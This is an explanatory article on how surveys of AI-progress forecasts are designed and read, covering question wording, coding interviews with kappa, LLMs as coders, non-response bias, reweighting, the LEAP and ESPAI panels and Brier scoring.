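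The medians therefore imply a sharp slowdown, with the task length growing by a factor of 2.3 in about eight months, then taking at least three more years to grow by roughly the same factor again. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, imply a milder slowdown. The panelists may not have meant to predict a slowdown, since they were answering two separate questions. A survey could check by showing people the growth rate their answers imply and letting them revise.

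### What people inside the laboratories report

People who work at AI companies see some of the evidence directly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

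Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, such as a shortage of computing power. A survey that asked only whether self-improvement is possible would therefore miss much of the disagreement, which is about how fast it would happen. Field and colleagues found some of the interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so the group isn't a cross-section of AI researchers.

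Researchers can also ask people how much AI already speeds up their work. METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI tools had changed the value of what they produced. Respondents estimated 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times as much for March 2027. Even these enthusiastic users expected a smaller gain in the coming year (25%) than in the previous one (54%). The true figures may be lower. METR's staff, who knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them, gave the lowest estimates of any group, and an early look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

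If each researcher does more valuable work, progress won't necessarily speed up by the same amount. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it five times as fast. Coding then takes 8% of the project's original time and the rest still takes 60%, so the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, unless AI also shortened the experiments and the thinking.

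The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory's capability index rises by 10 points every year, but this year it would have risen by only 5 without help from AI. Progress has not sped up relative to the trend, but it is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Two people at the laboratory could honestly give opposite answers unless the question specifies the baseline.

Outsiders can't easily check what laboratories report about their own progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Controlled experiments would help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which researchers were randomly assigned an older or a newer Claude model and had eight hours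 to make the same program run faster. The pilot doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, but it measures the gain from upgrading to a newer model rather than the gain from using AI at all.

### Choosing the start, the end and the measure

Anyone who writes a question about acceleration has to decide when the clock starts, what stops it, how long it runs and what should be speeding up. Earlier surveys made quite different choices:

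| Survey question | Start | What has to happen | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 2 or 30 years |
| ESPAI, better AI | AI does every task better and more cheaply | AI is vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 2 or 30 years |
| ESPAI, faster technology | The same | Technology improves dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 2 or 30 years |
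| ESPAI, argument | AI does nearly all research and development | Technological progress becomes over ten times faster | Under 5 years |
| METR pilot | Any time before 2029 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018–2024 | 2 years |

A question about sudden acceleration can miss it if the starting point is too advanced. AI may automate AI research long before it can do every task, including plumbing and surgery. If progress explodes at that earlier point, most of the explosion could be over before the period covered by ESPAI's question begins. The ability to do AI research is a better starting point for a question about AI improving itself.

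The end point needs a threshold that someone could check, because "vastly better" could mean twice as good to one respondent and a thousand times as good to another.

To measure the interval, a survey should ask about several periods, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 years, or ask people directly how long the interval will be. Subtracting one published median date from another can be badly misleading. For example, a third forecaster, Nadia, might expect AI to match professionals in 2040 and far surpass them in 2042. The median dates for Nadia, Lena and Mateo would then be 2040 and 2055, which are 15 years apart. But they expect intervals of 2, 25 and 1 years respectively, so the median interval is 2 years.

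The measure of progress used in a question matters because capability, research output and economic growth can speed up at different times. AI might design new drugs ten times as fast while clinical trials still take just as long, and a new drug adds little to the economy until patients can buy it. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) uses a threshold of 30% economic growth a year, compared with about 3% since 1900. The world economy would then double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. This is a tenfold increase, like ESPAI's example, but a person could reasonably think that technological progress will probably become ten times faster and still consider 30% growth very unlikely.

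A question that makes all of these choices explicit might read: "Suppose AI becomes able to complete month-long AI research projects as well as the best human researchers. What is the probability that, within 1, 3 and 10 years of that date, an agreed index of AI capability will rise as much in a single year as it did in the three years before that date?" Respondents could then give the probability, under the same condition and over the same periods, that the world economy will grow by 30% in a single year. The difference between a person's two answers would show how much they expect faster AI progress to speed up economic growth.

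## Sorting interviews and business polls into gradual and rapid camps

Business surveys often sort people into two camps, those who expect AI to bring gradual change and those who expect rapid change. The report on G2's 121 interviews is a useful example because it counts some of the same answers in more than one way, and the counts don't always match. G2 published it in June 2026 and updated it in September. Its main results on inevitability and pace were:

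- 55% saw AI as "inevitable and transformative", 43% saw it as powerful but not apocalyptic, and 2% were sceptical or uncertain
- 66% expected gradual change and 34% expected rapid change

G2 is a software marketplace that also sells custom studies to companies, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. According to G2's *Our Research Methodology*, clients don't write the questions or choose the participants, but they can suggest which findings to emphasise. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the report's main conclusion, that buyers want AI with safeguards, suits companies that sell such products.

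### How the interviews became percentages

G2 uses AI to conduct this kind of interview as well as to analyse the transcripts. A voice agent asks the questions and follows up when an answer is short or evasive.

G2's report says that people didn't have to "select from preset options", but G2's general methodology pairs closed questions with open follow-ups. The 66% counts people's own choices if the agent asked "Do you expect gradual or rapid change?", and an AI model's judgements about what people meant if it didn't. The second seems more likely, because G2's list of interview topics includes the *preferred* pace of adoption but not the expected pace of change.

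### Testing the 66%

If G2 had drawn a simple random sample, in which every business professional has the same chance of selection, the 95% margin of error for the 66% would be about 8 points:

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 121) = 0.084

The true share would then probably be between 58% and 74%, so we could be fairly confident that most professionals expected gradual change. The same calculation for the 55% who called AI inevitable and transformative gives a range of 46% to 64%, so that majority could easily be due to chance.

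However, G2 selected people for their direct experience with AI adoption, so the margin doesn't apply. Interviewing 12,100 people chosen in the same way would shrink the calculated margin to 0.8 points, but the sample would be no more representative of professionals in general. People who have experienced a slow software rollout may be unusually likely to expect gradual change, and people who dislike AI may refuse to be interviewed by it.

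Under the *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), researchers who don't use random selection should give a measure of precision only if they define it and explain the statistical model behind it. In a conference talk, the pollster Langer (2026) quoted blunter AAPOR advice that a margin of sampling error for a sample of volunteers is "misleading". G2 avoids this problem by giving no margin.

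More seriously, G2 gives no rule or time span for "gradual", so a manager who expects AI to take over half of her team's work within six years could belong in either camp.

G2 also put all 121 people into one camp or the other, with no category for vague answers. The report has twelve tables on different topics, and each accounts for everyone, with no category for people who didn't address the topic. The shortest interviews lasted six minutes, which leaves half a minute per topic, including the questions, so some answers must have been hard to classify. The published percentages correspond to about 80 people in the gradual camp and 41 in the rapid camp. If 20 of the first group and 5 of the second had been unclear, the result would have been 50% gradual, 30% rapid and 21% unclear.

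We can see how much the sorting matters from the question of how fast people *want* adoption to go, because G2 reports two codings of the same interviews:

| | Main table | Supporting text |
|---|---|---|
| Want faster adoption | 8% | 17% |
| Want slower adoption | 36% | 25% |

In the main table, people who want slower adoption outnumber those who want it faster by more than four to one, but in the supporting text the ratio is only about three to two. The share wanting faster adoption differs by 9 points, more than the margin of error a random sample would have had for the 66%. G2 doesn't explain the difference, but the second coding seems to use different categories, including 38% who "prefer a gradual rollout". "Gradual" therefore describes a preference in one part of the report and an expectation in another, and a coder could easily confuse the two.

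The report also classes 100% of respondents as expecting AI to be transformative and 2% as sceptical or uncertain. Both figures can be true, because a person can doubt the hype and still expect large changes. But the "transformative" category provides little information if it includes even the sceptics.

Similarly, 97% raised concerns about trust or misuse, yet G2 classed 17% as having low concern about the same things, so at least 14% must be in both groups. For dependence on AI, 93% raised concerns and 52% had low concern, an overlap of at least 45%. G2 most likely counted anyone who mentioned a risk as raising a concern, even if they said it didn't worry them much.

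### Writing rules for the coders

A better analysis would begin with a codebook, which lists the categories and gives a rule for each. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, recommends aiming for rules that a researcher who had no part in writing them could apply reliably. For the pace of change, they might be:

| Code | Rule |
|---|---|
| Rapid | Expects AI to change most jobs in their industry within five years |
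| Gradual | Expects this to take longer than five years |
| Little change | Doesn't expect AI ever to change most jobs in their industry |
| Mixed | Gives different speeds for different things, such as technology and regulation |
| Unclear | Gives no speed or date, or only says what speed they would like |

The five-year line is arbitrary, but at least readers can see where it is.

Without the last two codes, a coder would have to guess how to classify some of the answers that G2 quotes. A consulting manager said AI would be "embedded in every aspect of your life", like the internet. This is unclear, because the internet took decades to spread but many people remember it as a sudden change. Another interviewee gave a mixed answer, saying the technology was "advancing much faster" than regulation and institutions. A third said AI would "automate a huge portion, certainly", but gave no date.

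If a third of the answers are unclear, the interviewer probably needs a better question. Researchers should also separate vague answers from missing ones. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), a study of students' written answers, placed replies such as "NA" in an "Uncodable" category but left blanks out of the percentages.

Two people should then apply the rules to the same transcripts without seeing each other's codes. Halpin advises choosing the required level of agreement in advance and having a third person settle disagreements. If the coders negotiate, the more senior one may win, or they may trade concessions. The third person then clarifies the rules, records each change and the reason for it, and has the coders try again. Researchers should calculate agreement before anyone settles the disagreements, because afterwards it will always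 look perfect.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders classify all 121 interviews, using only "gradual" and "rapid" to keep the arithmetic simple. The numbers are invented:

| | Coder B: gradual | Coder B: rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: gradual | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Coder A: rapid | 11 | 30 | 41 |
| Total | 81 | 40 | 121 |

They agree on 100 of the 121 interviews, or 83%. But two people who assigned the labels at random, in the same proportions, would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

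- Observed agreement: 100 ÷ 121 = 0.826
- Chance that both say "gradual": (80 ÷ 121) × (81 ÷ 121) = 0.443
- Chance that both say "rapid": (41 ÷ 121) × (40 ÷ 121) = 0.112
- Total chance agreement: 0.443 + 0.112 = 0.555
- Kappa: (0.826 − 0.555) ÷ (1 − 0.555) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The coders achieved 61% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

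Coder A would report that 66% of people expect gradual change, and Coder B would report 67%, even though they disagree about 21 people. The disagreements nearly cancel out in the total, but they may not when an analyst compares smaller groups, such as executives and junior staff.

Researchers disagree about whether 0.61 is good enough. On a widely used scale from 1977, it just qualifies as "substantial" agreement. UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels the same range "moderate". *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and classes anything below 0.67 as unreliable. Alpha for this table is also 0.61, so the coding would count as unreliable by that standard.

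In a 2012 article for medical researchers, McHugh argues that the word "substantial" makes weak agreement sound acceptable, and that readers should have little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. If our coders had disagreed on one of the interviews they both called gradual, kappa would have been 0.59. McHugh's method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.76 for our kappa, so it makes little sense to treat 0.60 as a sharp boundary.

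McHugh advises reporting the percentage of agreement along with kappa, because either can mislead on its own. If each coder classed two of the 121 people as sceptics but chose different people, they would still agree on 117 interviews, or 97%, without agreeing on a single sceptic. Kappa would be about −0.02. If both coders classed everyone as expecting transformation, as G2 did, kappa couldn't be calculated, because chance agreement would be 100%.

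### AI as the coder

G2 says it used "multi-iteration validation and cross-verification" to check its AI coding. If this means running the analysis several times, it tests whether the AI gives consistent answers, but the AI could be consistently wrong. Using several models has a similar limitation. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* reports that three AI coders gave identical codes to 59% of the answers, and cautions that agreement between models doesn't establish that the codes match human judgement.

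To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare them with human codes. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers and compared its scores with those that two experts had agreed on. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.43 with the initial instructions, and between 0.49 and 0.61 after the team clarified the scoring rules and examples. Running the model ten times and taking the most common answer made less difference. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better, but they still need clear rules, including where the boundary between "gradual" and "rapid" lies.

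Small changes to the AI's instructions can also change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 5% for detecting humour but exceeded 65% for some attempts to classify ideology or how a text frames an issue. Sorting people into gradual and rapid camps seems closer to the harder tasks, because it depends on interpreting what they meant.

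Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human-coded texts often protected better against false positives than 100,000 coded by AI. G2 had only 121 interviews, none longer than 30 minutes, so two people could have coded every transcript. For a study with thousands of interviews, having people code a random sample and checking the AI against it would be more practical.

AAPOR's code requires researchers to publish the scheme they used to categorise material, name any AI platform that did the coding, and explain how people checked its work. If people did the coding, researchers must report the number of coders and any agreement statistics. G2 discloses that it used AI coding and staff review, but its report doesn't name the AI, publish the coding rules or give an agreement figure.

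### Closed polls of business audiences

Closed polls avoid most of these coding problems because respondents classify themselves, but the answer options can create new ones. SmarterX, a company with a podcast about AI, polls its listeners. One poll drew 80 responses, although an episode typically has about 11,000 downloads in its first week. SmarterX acknowledges that this is an informal survey of people who chose to take part.

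SmarterX's *85% of Professionals Push Back on 18-Month AI Automation Timeline (Informal Survey)* includes a question about AI-generated video that uses real people's likenesses. 22.5% chose "inevitable" from a list of answers that also included concerns such as consent and misinformation. A listener who considers such videos inevitable but worries most about consent would probably choose consent, so the other 77.5% don't necessarily think the videos are avoidable. We also can't compare the result with G2's 55%, because it concerns only one use of AI and because "inevitable" has a different meaning in each survey.

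The same poll asked about a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that most white-collar tasks would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very realistic | 8.8% |
| Partially realistic: some tasks, but not most | 50.0% |
| Too aggressive: meaningful automation is 3–5 years away | 35.0% |
| Unrealistic: underestimates the complexity of the work | 6.2% |

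The 85% in the headline combines the two middle answers. Oddly, it leaves out the people who disagreed most strongly, those who called the prediction unrealistic. Including them would raise the figure to 91%. An equally defensible headline would be that 59% found the prediction at least partially realistic. These figures all come from the same 80 responses, so readers need to see how many people chose each answer.

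The options also mix how many tasks AI will automate ("partially realistic") with when it will automate them ("too aggressive"). No option fits someone who expects meaningful automation in ten years. It's also unclear whether the 35% who chose three to five years belong in a "gradual" or a "rapid" camp.

Larger business polls have similar problems. Gartner's *Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026) reaches 80% by combining CEOs who expect a "high" degree of change with those who expect a "medium" degree. "Overhaul" may suit the first group, but it exaggerates the views of the second.

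### What a two-way split leaves out

Poll answers are much easier to interpret when the question states a time span. The consultancy Accenture found that 53% of senior executives expected measurable returns from AI within 12 months and 87% within 24 months. A poll that asked whether returns would come "soon" could have produced either figure, depending on what respondents thought "soon" meant.

Suppose ten managers say how many years AI will take to change most jobs at their companies, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20. If "rapid" means within five years, three of them expect rapid change and seven expect gradual change. If it means within ten years, the counts are reversed. An analyst can report both results only with the original numbers, which can't be recovered from the labels.

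A two-way split also hides how sure people are. Suppose everyone in G2's sample gave rapid change a 40% chance and gradual change a 60% chance. If each person had to choose the more likely option, all 121 would be in the gradual camp, and the report would show nobody expecting rapid change.

We can calculate how little the actual 66–34 split would tell us about probabilities, even if G2 had sorted everyone correctly. Assume that people in the gradual camp give rapid change a chance of anywhere from 0% to 50%, and people in the rapid camp give it 50% to 100%:

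- Lowest possible average: (0.66 × 0%) + (0.34 × 50%) = 17%
- Highest possible average: (0.66 × 50%) + (0.34 × 100%) = 67%

The same split could therefore come from a group that thinks rapid change is unlikely or from one that thinks it is twice as likely as not.

An interviewer could fix much of this by adding a question after the open discussion: "What is the probability that AI will have changed at least half of the tasks in your job by the end of 2028, and by the end of 2031?" The interviewer could then ask whether the person would call that gradual or rapid. Analysts would have the person's reasons, a dated forecast, and a label the person chose, and they could check their own coding of the open answers against that label.

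## Choosing respondents and checking that a second survey agrees

A survey with clear questions and careful coding can still mislead if the people who answer it aren't typical of the population being studied. Survey designers first choose that population, such as AI researchers, and then need a sampling frame, which is the list of people they can invite. People missing from the list can't take part, and most people on it usually ignore the invitation.

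### From invitations to results

For the economic effects survey, Karger and colleagues looked for economists in publication databases, at conferences on AI and the economy, and at the top 100 economics institutions. They looked for AI experts at leading AI companies, heavily funded start-ups and US think tanks. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 completed the survey. The team then removed 26 who did not meet its criteria, 21 of them economists. That left 121, or 2.5% of the experts contacted.

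The questionnaire's length probably explains much of this. It took eight hours on average, and few busy people will give up a working day, even at $100 an hour. Superforecasters, whom the team recruited through existing connections, were far more willing, and 38 of the 54 it contacted finished.

The UCL survey shows why a response rate needs a definition:

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
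|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their UCL survey. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace gives UCL's rate as 4% and compares it with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. But her 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% counts only people whose answers UCL analysed. It is fairer to compare the people who started each survey (15% for ESPAI and 7.6% for UCL) or those who reached the end (14% and 5.3%). ESPAI's rate was still about double or more, probably because AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, while UCL paid nothing and sent two.

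Rates this low are normal for large surveys of specialists. Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

### When some people answer more often

A low response rate can distort a survey's results when people's views affect whether they answer, a problem called non-response bias. It doesn't if the people who answer think like the people who don't.

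Suppose 1,000 people receive a survey, and 300 of them expect rapid change. If 20% of those 300 reply but only 10% of the other 700 do, there are 60 + 70 = 130 replies. Rapid change is then expected by 60 ÷ 130 = 46% of those who replied, compared with 30% of those who received the survey.

Inviting 100,000 people would produce 13,000 replies and the same 46%. A higher response rate may not help either. If 80% of the people expecting rapid change replied and 40% of the others did, the response rate would be 52% and the survey result would still be 46%.

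A very high response rate limits the possible error. If 900 of the 1,000 people reply, the survey result must fall between 22% and 33%, even if the 100 who don't reply all hold the same view. When the results include only 2.5% of people, the rest could hold almost any mix of views, so readers need other evidence that the respondents are typical.

### The dispute over ESPAI's respondents

In the 2023 ESPAI, half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Critics have questioned who took part in the survey and who paid for it. Scientific American reports that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly focuses on AI as a threat to human survival. Some researchers suspected that this funding influenced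 the questions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had invited authors from six leading AI venues but left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She was invited but didn't take part, because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people who are keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction didn't say how AI would cause it.

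Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that the team wrote to every author it could reach and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". She also reports several checks:

| Possible bias | What she checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People worried about AI were keener to answer | The median chance of extinction or similar among people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines | 5%, the same as for everyone |
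| Unworried people gave up when they saw the questions | How many people who answered anything reached the end | 95% |
| The sponsor's name attracted sympathisers | Response rates under different logos and affiliations in 2022 | No systematic difference |
| Some groups answered less often | Response rates by sex and place of study | 66% of the overall rate for women, 84% for people who took their first degree in Asia |

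The result for people who had thought little about the subject is the most persuasive, because they are unlikely to have answered out of concern about extinction. It isn't conclusive, since they may still differ from equally uninterested people who ignored the invitation. Grace acknowledges that the logo test was rough, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

Women's lower response rate can't have had much effect on the results. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers and responded at 66% of the overall rate, so they would be about 6.6% of respondents. Even if their average answer differed from men's by 20 percentage points, correcting the imbalance would move the overall average by less than one point.

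Most of these checks concern extinction, so we learn less from them about ESPAI's dates. Researchers who think human-level AI is far away might ignore a survey about its future, whatever they think about the risks. Analysts could test this by comparing the dates from respondents who had thought a lot about the subject with the dates from those who had barely considered it. Grace's clearest evidence about dates suggests the opposite bias. People who had studied in Asia answered less often and expected human-level AI sooner, so a more representative sample might have given a date earlier than 2047.

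Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the funding also went to paying respondents, to reduce non-response bias. This is a good answer to the charge of distorting results, but it doesn't fully answer the milder concern that a group interested in extinction will ask more questions about extinction, even if it asks them honestly.

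Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If researchers offered a random group, say, $500, many people who normally ignore surveys would probably answer. If their answers resembled everyone else's, people's opinions would seem to have little to do with whether they take part. The UCL survey had a lower response rate than ESPAI, so it needs this check even more.

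### What reweighting can and can't repair

Researchers can correct some imbalances by counting under-represented people more heavily. In the economic effects survey, 26% of the economists who took part had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those in the sampling frame. To correct this, each of the more experienced economists has to count as 57 ÷ 26 = 2.2 people, and each of the others as 43 ÷ 74 = 0.58. Suppose the more experienced economists gave rapid progress an average chance of 10% and the others gave it 16%. Reweighting would lower the overall average from 14.4% to 12.6%.

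Karger and colleagues also weighted the economists by continent, because 60% of participants worked in Europe, compared with 41% of the sampling frame. Raking, a common method for matching several characteristics, adjusts the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. The team didn't reweight the AI experts because there were too few, so those results describe the people who answered rather than AI experts in general.

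Reweighting can make a result depend heavily on a few people. The largest weight in the economic effects survey was 13 times the smallest, and one of the 69 economists accounted for 6% of the group's total weight. Reweighting sometimes changed the results noticeably. For example, it lowered the economists' median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

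Weights can't correct for a difference that the researchers haven't measured. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, suppose half are under 45 and half are older, and 30% of each half expect rapid change. If the people who expect rapid change are again twice as likely to answer, the respondents will have the same mix of ages as the full 1,000, so weighting by age will leave the estimate at 46%.

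LEAP's sample shows both the value of reweighting and its limits. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Giving these respondents less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results, which suggests that their overrepresentation didn't skew them. Staff at top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so the team roughly doubled their weight. But the staff who expect the fastest progress may have been too busy to respond, and giving more weight to the colleagues who did respond can't make up for those missing views.

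Weighting also can't add people who were never in the sampling frame. For example, ESPAI would not include an ethics researcher who publishes only at the conferences AI Impacts left out.

### The same scenarios in two samples

One way to test a survey is to put the same questions to a different sample. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version of the economic effects survey, including the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The table compares the median weights:

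| Group | Slow, economic effects survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economic effects survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| All experts | 30% | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

The median expert gave moderate progress about 50% in both surveys, but LEAP's median for rapid progress was twice the other survey's. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. With samples of 121 and 231 experts, random sampling would typically move each median by only a point or two, or perhaps five points because people favour round numbers.

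The mix of professions doesn't explain the gap either. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic effects survey and only 23% in LEAP, but the gap is just as large when we compare only the economists. The two surveys may have attracted different kinds of economist, though. In the economic effects survey, 43 of the 69 economists came from lists of people who study growth and technology generally, and only 24 from lists of people who study AI. Comparing only the economists who study AI would be a better test.

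Timing could also explain the difference. LEAP's panelists answered between 9 February and 2 March 2026, while the economic effects survey had been running since October, so some of its respondents hadn't seen the latest AI systems. But LEAP's experts had already given "rapid" an average of 23% in the summer of 2025, before the economic effects survey began. This suggests timing wasn't the main cause, though the evidence is weak because the 23% was an average vote share, not a median probability.

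The panel's experience may also have mattered. LEAP's panelists had been answering surveys for months, and could compare their forecasts with other people's in the Forecasting Research Institute's reports. Their answers were much closer together than those in the economic effects survey, where the middle half of experts gave slow progress between 18% and 60%. In LEAP, the range was about 12% to 31%. The public's range was also narrower in LEAP, at 20–35% compared with 20–60% in the economic effects survey.

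Seeing other people's forecasts could have this effect. The wording could too, if LEAP again asked for vote shares, because someone who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect many panelists to disagree. But neither explains why the experts' median for rapid progress doubled while the public's barely changed.

The amount of work may also have affected the answers. LEAP's early surveys took the median expert 44 minutes rather than eight hours. People willing to spend a day on a questionnaire may be unusually cautious, or spending a day studying economic history may make them more cautious. To find out, researchers could invite people from a single sampling frame and randomly assign them the long or short version.

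For now, a reasonable summary of the median expert's estimate for rapid progress is 10% to 20%, depending on the survey. The two samples agreed more closely on some other questions. Assuming rapid progress, for example, the median economist expected annual US economic growth of 3.3% around 2030 in one survey and 3.0% in the other.

### Asking the same people again

Asking the same people twice removes the problem of comparing different samples. In spring 2026, nine months after first asking it, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated LEAP's question about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The question used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

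A panelist's expected level is the sum of the levels, each multiplied by the probability the panelist gave it. For example, someone who gives 20% to level 7, 40% to level 8, 30% to level 9 and 10% to level 10 has an expected level of 8.3.

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
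| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their original forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

These individual changes could reflect new information, but people often give different numbers when they answer a difficult question twice, even if they have learned nothing in between. The 15% and 11% are about 40 and 29 people. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time, so the large changes are only weak evidence of a trend.

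The rise in the experts' average is harder to attribute to chance, because random changes in individual answers mostly cancel out across more than 200 people. But some influences can move many people in the same direction without telling them anything new about AI's long-term effects. For example, panelists might have answered after a week of dramatic headlines, or become used to imagining large changes after months of surveys about AI. Two rounds nine months apart aren't enough to distinguish these influences from genuine learning.

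To estimate short-term variation, the institute could ask a random fifth of the panel the same question again after three weeks, when little about AI's long-term prospects should have changed. Suppose the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.6 levels over three weeks and 0.9 levels over nine months. Squaring these gives variances of 0.36 and 0.81, so short-term variation would account for 0.36 ÷ 0.81 = 44% of the nine-month variation. The other 56% would reflect changes that took longer to develop.

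This method may underestimate random variation, because some people will remember their earlier answers and repeat them. It also can't show whether belonging to the panel changes people's views. To find out, the institute would need to ask new people from the same sampling frame the same question and compare their answers with the panelists'.

### Uncertainty and disagreement within LEAP

Murphy and colleagues have measured how much LEAP's forecasts vary within and between individuals. "Within" here means how uncertain a person is at one sitting, not how much their answer changes between surveys. A panelist could give a very narrow range in June and an equally narrow but completely different one in March.

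To measure uncertainty, the team asked panelists for a median forecast and for the values they thought had a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, then divided the total variance into two parts. Two invented panelists, forecasting the percentage of work hours that AI will assist, show how this works:

| Panelist | Average forecast | Standard deviation | Variance |
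|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 10% | 6 points | 36 |
| Priya | 30% | 8 points | 64 |

- Variation within individuals is the average of their variances: (36 + 64) ÷ 2 = 50.
- Variation between individuals is the variance of their average forecasts. Each is 10 points from the shared average of 20%, so this is 10² = 100.
- The total is 150, of which a third comes from uncertainty and two-thirds from disagreement.

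Across the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty this way, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. The split can depend on the date being forecast. For work hours assisted by generative AI, individuals' uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030. Both uncertainty and disagreement were greater in the forecasts for 2030, but disagreement grew faster.

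A panel can also show how much answers depend on a question's presentation. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in school lessons because so many people had misunderstood it. In the question about work hours, the starting figure may have influenced the forecasts. Panelists were told that AI currently assisted about 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure they were given. With a starting figure of 4.1%, the median forecast would have been about 37% if experts were thinking in multiples, but only about 20% if they were thinking in added percentage points.

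The work-hours question would suit the institute's framing tests. Showing a starting figure of 2% to one random half of the panel and 4.1% to the other would reveal how much that figure affects the forecast.

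## Comparing forecasts with what happened

Forecasts can all be wrong even if two surveys agree and panelists repeat their answers nine months later. If most AI researchers share a mistaken assumption, a second sample of them will probably share it too. Finding such errors requires waiting for the outcomes and scoring the forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. But one well-calibrated forecaster can be far more useful than another. Suppose Rosa and Samir forecast the same 20 events, of which ten happen. Rosa gives every event 50%. Samir gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, and 10% to the other ten, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Samir's forecasts help you tell which events are likely to happen.

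The Brier score measures this difference by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Rosa scores 0.25 on every event. Samir scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each of the 18 events where he favored the correct outcome and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.09.

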